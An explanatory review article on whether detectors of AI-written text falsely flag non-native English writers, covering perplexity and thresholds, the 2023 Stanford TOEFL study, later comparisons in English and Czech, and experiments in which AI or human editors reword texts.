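# Bias of GPT-text detectors against non-native English writers

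## How detectors score text, and what the 2023 Stanford study found

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven widely used detectors of AI-written text labelled most of a set of English exam essays by non-native writers as machine-made. The detectors labelled nearly all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) as human-written.

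A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an AI model wrote a text. It uses only the text itself, with no access to drafts, keystrokes or anything else about the writer. Companies and hobbyists brought out many detectors in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and universities worried about cheating were immediately interested. The five Stanford researchers (Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul, Yining Mao, Eric Wu and James Zou) ran their tests in March 2023, posted a preprint and published the study in the journal *Patterns* that July.

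### Perplexity, thresholds and false positives

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position, a model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. After "on the other", the token "hand" gets a high probability and "lampshade" a very low one. Anyone with access to a model can therefore use it to calculate the probability of each token in a finished essay.

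Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 2.8. This means that the tokens were on average about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. If the writer had picked less expected tokens, with probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.01, the average would be 2.88 and the perplexity about 17.8. Some studies report the average itself, the average surprise per token, under the name entropy, which always ranks texts in the same order as perplexity.

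Low perplexity means predictable wording. A columnist at The Hechinger Report, an education news site, gave "banal" as an example of a word that a detector might not predict, and that could therefore make a text look human. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it, so the same essay will get one value from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and another from a newer model with different training.

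A detector labels a text AI-written when the text's score is above a set threshold. If the score is based on perplexity, low perplexity gives a high score. *Prediction Data from GPT Detectors*, Couch's public package of the Stanford study's data, gives each detector's output as a number between 0 and 1 and labels anything above 0.5 "AI". A text that scores 0.6 is therefore labeled AI-written, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would be labeled human. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged but lets more machine text through.

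A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that get this label. The rate means little unless one also knows how much AI-written text the detector catches at the same threshold. A program that labeled every text as human-written would have a false positive rate of zero but would catch no AI-written text.

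### Two ways of arriving at a score

Probability-based detectors score text using a language model's word probabilities, without training on labelled examples. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (Liang, 2026), the dissertation of the study's lead author, lists perplexity, entropy, log-probability and the frequency of uncommon word sequences among the early measures. DetectGPT, a later method, measures how a text's probability changes when its wording is altered slightly. AI text tends to sit near a local peak, so small changes make it less probable. All of these methods work best with probabilities from the model that produced the text. Companies keep the big commercial models closed, so detectors usually have to use a different model's probabilities.

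Trained classifiers learn from examples of human-written and AI-written text, then score a new text by the features that distinguished the two. Liang mainly criticizes them for overfitting, meaning they do well on texts and models like those in their training data and worse on others. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for testing detectors for bias, groups detectors in much the same way and describes research on detector bias as sparse.

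The research group Epoch AI compared commercial detectors using their makers' own descriptions. According to those descriptions, GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness" (how much perplexity varies across a text), while Originality.ai and Pangram are trained classifiers.

Both probability-based detectors and trained classifiers could mistake the work of a writer with a narrow English vocabulary for AI text. In a probability-based detector, common words in common orders have high probabilities, which lowers perplexity whoever the writer is. Trained classifiers may pick up a similar bias from their training data. The Stanford researchers told Optics & Photonics News that models such as GPT produce simple words because their training pushes them towards average human speech. If the human-written examples in a classifier's training data come mostly from fluent writers, plain wording becomes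 a cue for AI, and a learner's essay scores closer to AI text. Whether this happens in a given product depends on its training texts, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

### The comparison of TOEFL and US essays

The non-native group consisted of 91 essays written for the TOEFL (Test of English as a Foreign Language), which many universities ask foreign applicants to take. Liang and colleagues collected them from a Chinese educational forum and used only essays from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The native group consisted of 88 essays by US eighth-graders from the Hewlett Foundation's Automated Student Assessment Prize dataset. The seven detectors, which the researchers accessed on 15 March 2023, were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

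The seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the eighth-graders' essays. *Are GPT detectors fair?*, a reanalysis of the published data by the statistics software project tidymodels, shows that 390 of the 637 judgements on TOEFL essays (91 essays, seven detectors) were wrong. The 5.2% figure corresponds to 32 wrong judgements out of 616. Press reports on the journal version, including Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), give 61.3% for the TOEFL essays, but the count supports 61.2%.

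All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 19.8%. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, or 97.8%.

If each detector had flagged 61% of the essays independently of the others, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays, but they actually had 18 in common. The detectors were therefore largely wrong about the same essays, so a teacher who checked a suspicious essay with a second and third detector would have got much less independent confirmation than it seemed.

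The 97.8% figure counts the essays that at least one of the seven detectors flagged, so adding detectors can raise it but never lower it. The news site Rappler quotes the journal's wording, "at least one detector flagged 97.8%" of the essays, which is commonly misread as the error rate of a single detector. Single detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of the essays by non-native writers and between 0% and 12% of those by native writers, according to the blog AI Weirdness, which read the rates off the study's chart.

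The reanalysis by tidymodels allows a closer look at five of the seven. It reports, for each, the gap between the false positive rates of the two groups:

| Detector | Gap in false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Crossplag | 46 |
| ZeroGPT | 48 |
| GPTZero | 51 |
| OpenAI | 55 |
| Originality.AI | 71 |

The native group behind these gaps includes US college application essays and abstracts from a Stanford computer science course as well as the 88 eighth-graders' essays. The detectors were wrong in only 59 of 1,831 judgements about this whole group, roughly 3%. With 91 TOEFL essays, the margin of error on any one detector's rate is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the order of the first four means little, but Originality.AI does differ from them. It was also second only to GPTZero at ranking AI texts above human ones, so a school choosing on overall accuracy could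 easily have picked the program with the largest gap of the five.

These rates depend on the threshold. Couch's threshold of 0.5 reproduces the 61.2% exactly, and a stricter one could only have lowered it. But a stricter threshold could also have missed more AI-written text, and the detectors already missed most of it. At 0.5, 2,559 of the 3,717 judgements on AI-written texts were "human", though the researchers had reworded many of those texts to test whether they would evade detection. Even GPTZero, the best of the seven on this measure, would have scored a random AI text higher than a random human text only 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

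Here, "bias" means only a difference in false positive rates between groups of human writers. According to the tidymodels analysis, calling such a difference unfair also requires a view about which errors matter to whom. A student who wrote an essay unaided will care about the false positive rate for people who write as that student does, while an instructor may care more about the AI essays that go undetected.

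### The evidence that perplexity was the reason

Liang and colleagues argue that non-native writers use a narrower range of words and constructions, which gives their text lower perplexity, and that detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Zou said more bluntly in *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that perplexity tracks the sophistication of writing, in which non-native speakers will naturally trail. The study supports this explanation with two pieces of observational evidence and an experiment in which ChatGPT reworded the essays.

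The first comparison is within the TOEFL set. The researchers measured every essay's perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which they chose because it is open. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73 (P ≈ 0.0001), which is good evidence that predictable wording was associated with unanimous flagging. Differences between TOEFL candidates and American schoolchildren cannot explain this association, because every essay came from the same exam and the same forum. Another factor associated with low perplexity still could, such as a stock essay structure or a common exam topic.

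The researchers also analyzed the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The conference's submission deadline and author-response period both fell before ChatGPT's release, so the abstracts are very unlikely to contain text written by ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than those by authors based in English-speaking countries (P = 0.035). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' scores (P = 0.033), so weaker papers are unlikely to explain it.

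I would lean much less on this second result: 

the analysis covers perplexity only, with no detector verdicts, and it uses the country where authors work as a stand-in for their first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object to the same shortcut in a different study, on the grounds that many authors at US institutions grew up or trained in non-English environments. Random errors of that sort would tend to blur a real difference rather than create one. Systematic differences between countries, in research topics or in house style, could create one.

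Liang and colleagues name only one test for their comparisons of perplexity, a paired t-test with a one-sided alternative, and Liang keeps the same wording in the dissertation chapter that adapts the journal article. A paired test compares each item with its own counterpart, such as an essay before and after rewording. But the 18 flagged essays have no counterparts among the other 73, and an abstract from Beijing has no counterpart among those from Boston. SciPy, the software the researchers used, returns an error when the two lists in a paired test differ in length, so they most likely ran an ordinary unpaired test for these comparisons and described it imprecisely.

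The use of a one-sided test matters more, because a one-sided P-value of 0.035 corresponds to a two-sided P-value of about 0.07, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05. Doubling the P-value for the flagged TOEFL essays makes no practical difference.

### What the design can and cannot carry

The first weakness that Liang and colleagues concede is sample size, which is the least troubling one for the headline comparison. With about 90 essays on each side, chance does not explain the gap between 5% and 61%. But a small sample from one source cannot represent non-native writers in general. The researchers report where they found the TOEFL essays and when the essays dated from, but not each writer's first language or exam score. The result concerns people who prepared for one English exam and whose essays reached one Chinese website, and some of those essays may well have been model answers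 or relied on memorised phrases. It does not show how the detectors would have treated the writing of a Spanish-speaking novelist or a German doctoral student.

The larger difficulty is that the two groups differ in much more than their first language. The TOEFL candidates were probably older than the eighth-graders and were writing for a language exam, and their essays came from a website rather than a research dataset. Any of these differences could affect how predictable a text is. For instance, a 13-year-old's misspellings and odd phrasing would raise perplexity.

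One version of the preprint partly answers the point about age. Liang and colleagues compare the same 91 TOEFL essays with 70 US college application essays, whose writers would have been much closer in age to TOEFL candidates, and again report near-perfect accuracy on the American essays. Youth alone therefore cannot explain why the detectors correctly classified the native group's essays, but the difference in task still might. Most of the application essays came from a web page of successful examples, and a polished personal story written over weeks is very different from a timed exam answer. The researchers also only presume that native speakers wrote the application essays. Couch warns that the "native" labels in the data are coarse and may include non-native writers.

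The researchers note that most of the seven detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model, and they caution that results could differ with a newer one. They tested only the perplexity-based and trained detectors then in common use, leaving out DetectGPT, which needed far too much computing power for wide deployment. Quill and OpenAI withdrew their free checkers in the summer of 2023. GPTZero now reports that version 5.0 of its detector flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. That is a real change from March 2023, but it is a weak test of fairness because the essays have been public for years and any maker can tune a product against them.

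Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and ask for larger and more varied datasets, but they strongly caution against using detectors in evaluation or education, especially on the work of non-native speakers. They want future methods to stop relying on perplexity alone and suggest watermarks as one alternative. In the journal version, as quoted by Times Higher Education, they write that the design of many detectors "inherently discriminates" against non-native authors.

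Testing seven programs on 91 essays on a single day cannot establish that detectors are "inherently" biased. The advice to teachers requires much less evidence. In the spring of 2023, a teacher with a flagged essay from a student who wrote like these TOEFL candidates needed to know only that the programs got such essays wrong more often than right, whether vocabulary, exam technique or GPT-2 caused the errors.

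## Later comparisons of native and non-native writers

Liang and colleagues found a gap of 56 percentage points using 179 essays. Later researchers have used far more essays, other detectors and, in one case, another language. Most of the gaps they found are much smaller, and in some cases the detectors wrongly flagged native writers more often than non-native writers.

### Detectors built for one exam

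ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL and the GRE (an entrance exam for graduate schools), holds essays by large numbers of native and non-native writers answering the same questions. For *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang and three colleagues at ETS collected 10,000 GRE essays by candidates and had ChatGPT write another 10,000, covering 50 questions. They then trained classifiers on linguistic features from e-rater, ETS's automatic essay scorer, and on perplexity measured with GPT-2. The best classifier was nearly 100% accurate on essays not used in training, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native English speakers.

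So a detector can use perplexity, even GPT-2's perplexity, without disadvantaging non-native writers. The likely reason is that a classifier trained on thousands of human-written GRE essays, many by non-native candidates, can learn that plain wording is common in human writing. Near-perfect accuracy also leaves little room for a difference in error rates between large groups.

However, these were purpose-built detectors, and the team tested them on the kind of essay they were trained on. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that this is easier than checking coursework because a standardised test has fixed questions, limited time and supervised candidates, and the testing company has plenty of authentic answers to train on. Hao, who also worked on the GRE study, calls accurate detection in open settings an unresolved challenge. A university cannot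 infer from the GRE result that the detector it licenses is fair to its own students.

### American school essays

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 publicly available detectors, counting variants of the same program separately, on 41,743 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. English-language learners wrote 10,664 of the essays. This category is narrower than non-native writers because it excludes bilingual students whose schools no longer record them as learning English. Counting those students as non-learners would tend to make any gap between the groups look smaller.

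The researchers set each detector's threshold on a separate sample of human and AI essays, at the point where it wrongly flagged human essays as often as it missed AI ones. Twelve of the 16 detectors then gave learners' essays higher average scores, closer to "AI", than other students' essays. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference exceeded 0.05 for only three detectors: a version of DeTeCtive (0.180), Ghostbuster (0.143) and ZipPy (0.135).

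Stowe and colleagues base their main conclusions on a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a writer or text contributes to a detector's errors while holding the others constant. The characteristics were gender, race, economic status, learner status, and the essay's length and perplexity. After these adjustments, being a learner made a false positive significantly more likely for ten detectors and significantly less likely for two. The effect was significant and sizeable for only four detectors: the three above and a version of BiScope.

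Adjusting for perplexity is questionable because it can remove the effect of the mechanism that Liang and colleagues proposed. If a detector flagged more learners only because their wording is more predictable, a regression comparing them with other students at the same perplexity would find no effect of learner status, even though more learners were falsely accused. The adjustment can also produce an effect against learners. RADAR's unadjusted scores were very slightly lower for learners, but the regression found a significant effect against them.

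The researchers call an effect "sizeable" if it accounts for more than 5% of the regression's predictive power, which is a share relative to the other factors and not a measure of the gap itself. By this definition, the detector BiScope has a sizeable effect with an unadjusted difference of only 0.016, while the detector Glimpse does not, even though its difference is 0.047. The unadjusted differences are a better guide to what a student would face. Most of them are also small, so the finding of mostly small gaps does not depend on the regression.

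The detectors with the largest gaps were also poor at detecting AI text. On a benchmark of similar essays, ZipPy and the DeTeCtive variant ranked an AI text above a human one less than half the time, and Ghostbuster did so 67% of the time. The three best detectors (Desklib, Glimpse and Binoculars) did so more than 90% of the time, and their unadjusted differences were all below 0.05. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate a detector was, the less writer and text characteristics tended to explain its errors (a correlation of about −0.49).

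Many of the learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, a collection that contains only learners' work. The regression does not adjust for the source collection or the essay question, so part of any difference between the groups could come from differences between the collections.

In comparisons of smaller groups, seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the essays, but only one did so for White learners. This may reflect a large racial difference among learners, but counting significant results exaggerates the contrast because the dataset has 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners. A difference would have to be nearly three times as large among the White learners to reach the same level of significance. Most detectors also flagged essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students more often, and essays by Black students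 less often, but these comparisons did not separate learners from non-learners.

Stowe and colleagues gave three professionals with experience of detecting fakes a mixture of student essays and continuations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their accuracy was 45%, 49% and 53%, when guessing would give 50%. None showed a significant bias against learners, but random guessing would also be unbiased. With three judges and as few as 25 human-written essays per group for each judge, the test could have detected only a very large bias.

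### The same detectors at different thresholds

*BAID*, the benchmark from researchers at Grammarly's parent company Superhuman, covers four of the same detectors. Its data include roughly 4,000 human-written essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students, all from ASAP 2.0, one of the three collections that Stowe and colleagues used. *BAID* keeps each detector's default threshold and reports the share of human-written essays correctly identified as such. The false positive rate is 100% minus that share.

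| Detector | False positives, learners (*BAID*) | False positives, others (*BAID*) | Gap in *BAID* (percentage points) | Difference in average score (Stowe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% | 8 | 0.001 |
| E5 | 80% | 76% | 4 | 0.029 |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% | 2 | −0.006 |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% | 6 | 0.135 |

All four gaps in *BAID* disadvantage the learners. E5 and ZipPy flagged more than three-quarters of the human-written essays in each group, so they are unsuitable for student work at these settings, whatever the gap.

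The two sets of results for Desklib are harder to reconcile. In *BAID*, it recognised 77% of learners' essays and 85% of other students' essays, a difference far too large to be due to chance with this many essays. But Stowe and colleagues found almost no difference.

The thresholds probably explain most of this. At its default setting in *BAID*, Desklib caught about 99% of the AI-written essays but also flagged 15% to 23% of the human-written ones. Stowe and colleagues' benchmark figures imply that at their threshold Desklib missed 4% of AI essays and flagged only about 2% of human ones. With so few human essays flagged, an eight-point gap between two large groups is hardly possible. The learners' essays could still have scored somewhat higher on average, but with too few above the stricter threshold for the difference to show.

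Differences between the essay collections could also have contributed. Settling this would require running Desklib on one set of essays at both thresholds. If the explanation is right, a school could remove most of Desklib's gap by changing one setting, though it would miss a few more AI essays. Any claim that Desklib is biased against learners would also need to specify the threshold.

### Asian learners at different levels of English

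*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) compares writers by proficiency level instead of dividing them into two groups. Li and Wan took essays by 2,569 people from a collection of writing by Asian learners of English, which also includes a small native-speaking group. Everyone wrote on the same two topics, a ban on smoking in restaurants and part-time jobs for students, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 comparison. Li and Wan then had twelve AI models write matching essays, imitating writers of each background. They ran ten detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human-written essays overall.

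They conclude that proficiency affected the accuracy of all ten detectors and that language background affected nine, and they warn about unfairness to particular groups of writers. The results tables mostly show lower accuracy for native speakers than for non-native writers. In the comparison without adjustments, seven of the ten detectors were least accurate for native speakers. Two were most accurate for native speakers, but both were close to 50% accurate overall, which is no better than guessing.

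Accuracy is an awkward measure of this bias because it combines two kinds of error, flagging human essays and missing AI ones. A detector could be less accurate on "native" texts only because AI-generated text is harder to detect when it imitates native speakers' writing, which would not harm native speakers.

For one detector, Binoculars, it is possible to separate the two errors. Li and Wan report its accuracy against each AI model in turn, using the same human essays each time and an equal number of AI essays. If f is the false positive rate and c is the share of AI essays caught, then

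accuracy = ½(1 − f) + ½c

Binoculars reached nearly the same maximum accuracy against several of the AI models within each group of writers. This is probably because it caught essentially all of those models' essays (c = 1), which would make every remaining error a false positive and give a false positive rate of f = 2(1 − accuracy). The levels below come from the European scale of language proficiency, where A2 is elementary and B2 is upper intermediate.

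| Writers | Highest accuracy of Binoculars | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 99.0% | 2% |
| B1, lower | 98.1% | 4% |
| B1, upper | 97.4% | 5% |
| B2 | 96.1% | 8% |
| Native speakers | 87.5% | 25% |

These rates average 4.9% when weighted by the number of writers, close to the 5% that Li and Wan set, which is good evidence that the calculation is sound. Binoculars, a probability-based detector, therefore wrongly flagged essays more often as the writers' English improved, and most often when the writers were native speakers.

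The 25% rate for native speakers is imprecise because it comes from only 146 essays by 73 writers, but the true rate is unlikely to be as low as 5%. The low rates for learners are partly due to the study's design, because learners made up 97% of the writers, and a threshold that flags 5% of all human essays has to flag about 5% of theirs. The ranking of the groups is more informative than their rates, and it is the reverse of what one would expect from the 2023 study.

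### Czech, and the effect of mistakes

*Different Time, Different Language*, by Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), offers an explanation for such reversals. They first remeasured the 2023 essays with Llama 3.2 1B, a much newer model than GPT-2. The TOEFL essays had a mean entropy of 2.50 (a perplexity of about 12) and the US eighth-graders' essays had 2.99 (about 20), so the original difference in perplexity was not specific to GPT-2.

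They then compared 450 essays by non-native students of Czech with 450 essays of similar length by Czech schoolchildren. This time the non-native essays had higher entropy, 3.48 against 3.19, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. In a smaller comparison of 29 essays by proficient non-native writers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18, the non-native mean was again higher (2.97 against 2.85), but not significantly.

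According to Al Ali and colleagues, two features of non-native writing affect its entropy in opposite ways. A limited vocabulary lowers entropy, as the 2023 study argued. Grammatical and spelling errors raise it, because a language model gives a low probability to a misspelt word or a wrong ending. Which effect is larger depends on the language. Czech nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings, so a learner has many chances to choose an improbable one. English has few endings, so a learner who keeps to simple words can write a page that is easy for a model to predict.

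The proficient non-native writers fit this account, since their essays had much lower entropy than those of the main non-native group (2.97 against 3.48). The pattern for Binoculars in Li and Wan's data also fits if the weaker writers made more mistakes. If the account is right, the writers most at risk from a perplexity-based detector are those who write correct, simple English, rather than the weakest writers. Many of the TOEFL essays may have been written in such English, especially any that were model answers.

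Al Ali and colleagues also tested three detectors on the Czech essays and found no systematic bias. A simple classifier based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the schoolchildren's, but the difference was not significant. Plagramme, a commercial detector tested on only 100 essays from each group, wrongly flagged two non-native essays and one by a schoolchild.

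The third detector, which the researchers built by training a Czech language model called RobeCzech, at first seemed strongly biased. It flagged 47.6% of the non-native essays and 28.4% of the native ones. The non-breaking space, a formatting character, caused this difference. It appeared only in the native schoolchildren's files, and the detector had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the false positive rate for native writers rose to 57.6%. A retrained version that was less sensitive to such characters flagged 32.6% of non-native and 37.7% of native essays. Formatting differences could also distort other comparisons that take each group's writing from a different source, including the 2023 study.

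These results are weak evidence that Czech detectors in general are fair. Both detectors the researchers built were unreliable outside their training material, and the word-frequency classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. Only Plagramme performed well enough that a university might use it.

Plagramme did show a gap in English. On the original 2023 essays, it wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That 23.1% error rate is far below the 61% average of 2023, but still substantial. Its scores had almost no correlation with entropy, so predictable wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, and Al Ali and colleagues do not identify another.

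This 23-point gap is larger than any gap between learners and other students in Stowe and colleagues' study or *BAID*, and it comes from the same 91 essays as the original result. Something particular to those essays may account for part of the 2023 gap. A cleaner test is to change the wording of a single essay and see whether the detector's verdict changes. Comparing more groups of writers is unlikely to isolate the effect of the essays, because the groups will always differ in more than language.

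## Experiments that change the wording of a text

Rewording a text does not change its author or topic, so any change in a detector's output must come from the rewording. But any rewriter leaves traces in the text, and if the rewriter is an AI model, a detector may respond to those traces.

### The two edits of 2023

Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the 91 TOEFL essays to resemble a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate of the seven detectors fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. The detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the original essays but only one of the reworded ones. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the 88 US essays, the average false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Perplexity also changed as the researchers had predicted, rising significantly in the enriched essays and falling significantly in the simplified ones.

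The two edits almost reversed the original gap. Detectors misclassified the American essays with simplified wording nearly as often as they had the original TOEFL essays, though the American essays still had the same writers and topics.

However, ChatGPT had partly written all of the edited essays, so "false positive" no longer has a clear meaning for them. This matters much less for the enriched TOEFL essays than for the other edited essays. The detectors flagged the enriched essays far less often than the originals, even though they contained more AI-written text. Traces of ChatGPT should have raised the rate, so they cannot explain the fall, and the detectors must have been responding to the wording.

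The results for the simplified US essays are harder to interpret. The detectors may have flagged these essays because the words were plain, as the researchers argue, or because they correctly detected ChatGPT's rewriting. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed essays that ChatGPT had rewritten without making the vocabulary simpler or richer. The rise from 5.2% to 56.7% is therefore weaker evidence than the fall from 61.2% to 11.8%, although the changes are similar in size.

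Even the TOEFL result may involve more than vocabulary, because ChatGPT could have corrected errors or restructured sentences while it changed the words. Correcting errors tends to lower perplexity, but the perplexity of these essays rose, so the richer vocabulary must have outweighed any corrections.

### Making AI text harder to detect

Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording on text that was AI-written from the start. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote 31 college admission essays, then revised them in richer language. Before the revision, at least one of the seven detectors identified all 31 essays. Afterwards, none identified more than four (13%). For 145 scientific abstracts, the highest detection rate fell from 68% to 28%. Perplexity rose significantly in both cases.

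Each of these rates is the highest among the seven detectors, so the rates before and after the revision may come from different detectors. They do show that none of the seven caught most of the revised texts.

A detector that relies on predictable wording can therefore flag plain writing by a human and miss ornate writing by a machine. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Liang and colleagues point out that non-native writers might, paradoxically, need AI to enrich their vocabulary to avoid being falsely accused of using it.

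### Rewritten text in later evaluations

The 2023 results come from tests of ChatGPT-3.5 and the detectors available that spring. Later evaluations of newer models and detectors had different results when AI edited human writing.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 human texts written before language models were widely used and had five models polish them to varying degrees. They tested 12 detectors, with thresholds chosen for the highest accuracy on unedited human and AI texts. Every detector flagged more of the minimally polished texts than of the originals. GLTR, a probability-based detector, flagged 6.8% of the originals but 40.9% of the texts after GPT-4o made extremely minor changes. After similarly minor changes by Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts, respectively.

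This is the opposite of what happened when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, probably because the tasks were different. Light polishing fixes punctuation and smooths awkward phrases, which makes text more predictable, while enriching the vocabulary makes it less predictable. Formatting may also have contributed. In an example that Saha and Feizi print, GPT-4o added commas and capital letters to a diary entry and also put asterisks around film titles, as chatbots often do.

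Many detectors were also poor at distinguishing minor AI editing from major editing. RoBERTa-large, a trained classifier, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so a flag from such a detector gives almost no indication of how much of the work the AI did.

The effect also appears in Arabic, though it is much smaller. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o as the detector recognised 99.2% of unedited human articles as human-written. That share fell to 95.3% after Llama 3 70B polished the articles at a 10% setting, and to 87.0% at a 25% setting. Polishing by some other models made less difference.

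Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested recent versions of Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash refined the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The instructions allowed Gemini to rewrite freely, so these rates do not apply to a simple grammar check. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on whether the institution permits this kind of help.

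How well detectors catch AI text after rewriting depends on the kind of rewriting. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark of matched texts, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the unedited human texts. The two best detectors then gave these results:

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT flagged | Binoculars flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 91% | 94% |
| Written by AI, rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
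| Written by a human, rewritten by AI | 31% | 15% |

An ordinary second pass by the same model hid only a little of the AI text from detection. Perrone and Romano treat the low rates in the last row as a failure to detect AI involvement. But the same rates also mean that people who used AI only to improve the prose of their own text saw their chance of being flagged rise from 1% to between 15% and 31%. The models also changed the human texts more than the AI texts, so who wrote the original may not fully explain the difference between the last two rows.

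*Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT's answers. After light rewriting, every detector separated them from human text at least as well as before. Heavier rewriting cut the detection rate of the worst-affected detector from 99.5% to 67.5%. Many scores moved close to the 0.5 threshold rather than far into the human range, so a lower threshold would catch some of these texts but also produce more false positives.

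Tools designed to evade detection were much more effective. After Karr and colleagues ran the Gemini texts through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4% of them. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning. A researcher who had Gemini polish an abstract was therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who used the rewriting tool to disguise AI text.

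They also found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. Under the 2023 account, plain wording should have scored higher. But the analysis combines original abstracts with Gemini's rewrites, and Gemini may use more academic words, so the correlations don't show that detectors have become less likely to flag people who write plainly.

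### Professional editing by humans

When human editors rewrite a text, the rewriting leaves no AI traces for detectors to pick up. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025, before and after editing. The documents came from Wordvice, a company whose native-speaking editors correct English texts by non-native writers. About 53% were submitted for academic editing and 38% were for university admission, so the collection covers more than research manuscripts.

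The most useful results come from the documents of 2018 to 2022, which almost entirely predate ChatGPT. Any flag on these is very likely a false positive. The table gives the rates for seven of the detectors:

| Detector | Type | False positives before editing | False positives after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Probability-based | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
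| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability-based | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Probability-based | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Probability-based | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a document and MAGE less likely. A non-native writer who pays for editing therefore cannot know whether it will raise or lower the risk of a false accusation without knowing which detector the reader will use.

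The spread from 0% to 100% is less informative than it looks, because for several detectors the rate depends mainly on the formula Park and colleagues used to convert the detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1. They then applied the same threshold of 0.5 to every detector. The log-likelihood detector, for example, measures perplexity in another form, and with this formula it labels any text with a perplexity below about 148 as AI-written. Almost any ordinary prose would be far below that, as the 2023 essays were when Al Ali and colleagues remeasured them. This detector could therefore be expected to flag nearly every document, and it flagged 99.8% of them. The log-rank formula has the same problem.

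Park and colleagues state that the changes after editing do not depend on the threshold. This is true of the scores, but a false positive rate changes only when scores cross the threshold, and it cannot rise if the detector already flags every text. Their appendix gives somewhat different rates for the same period, with MAGE's falling from 21.9% to 8.9% and Fast-DetectGPT's rising from 24.7% to 30.1%, so the direction of these two changes is more reliable than their exact size. MAGE's scores fell more for documents that the editors had revised more heavily.

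Editing made less difference in documents from 2023 to 2025, where MAGE's flag rate fell only from 10.1% to 7.0%. Some of these writers may have used AI before they sent in their drafts, so flags on their documents cannot be counted as false positives.

The editors' work had a much smaller effect than ChatGPT's enrichment of the TOEFL essays, which cut the average rate by 49 percentage points. One likely reason is that the editors corrected and smoothed the writing without enriching its vocabulary. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the ratio of different words to total words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412, and words became barely longer. Since errors raise perplexity, removing them while leaving the vocabulary alone should make a text more predictable. Consistent with this, log-likelihood scores, which are higher for more predictable text, rose slightly after editing, and they rose most in the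 most heavily edited documents.

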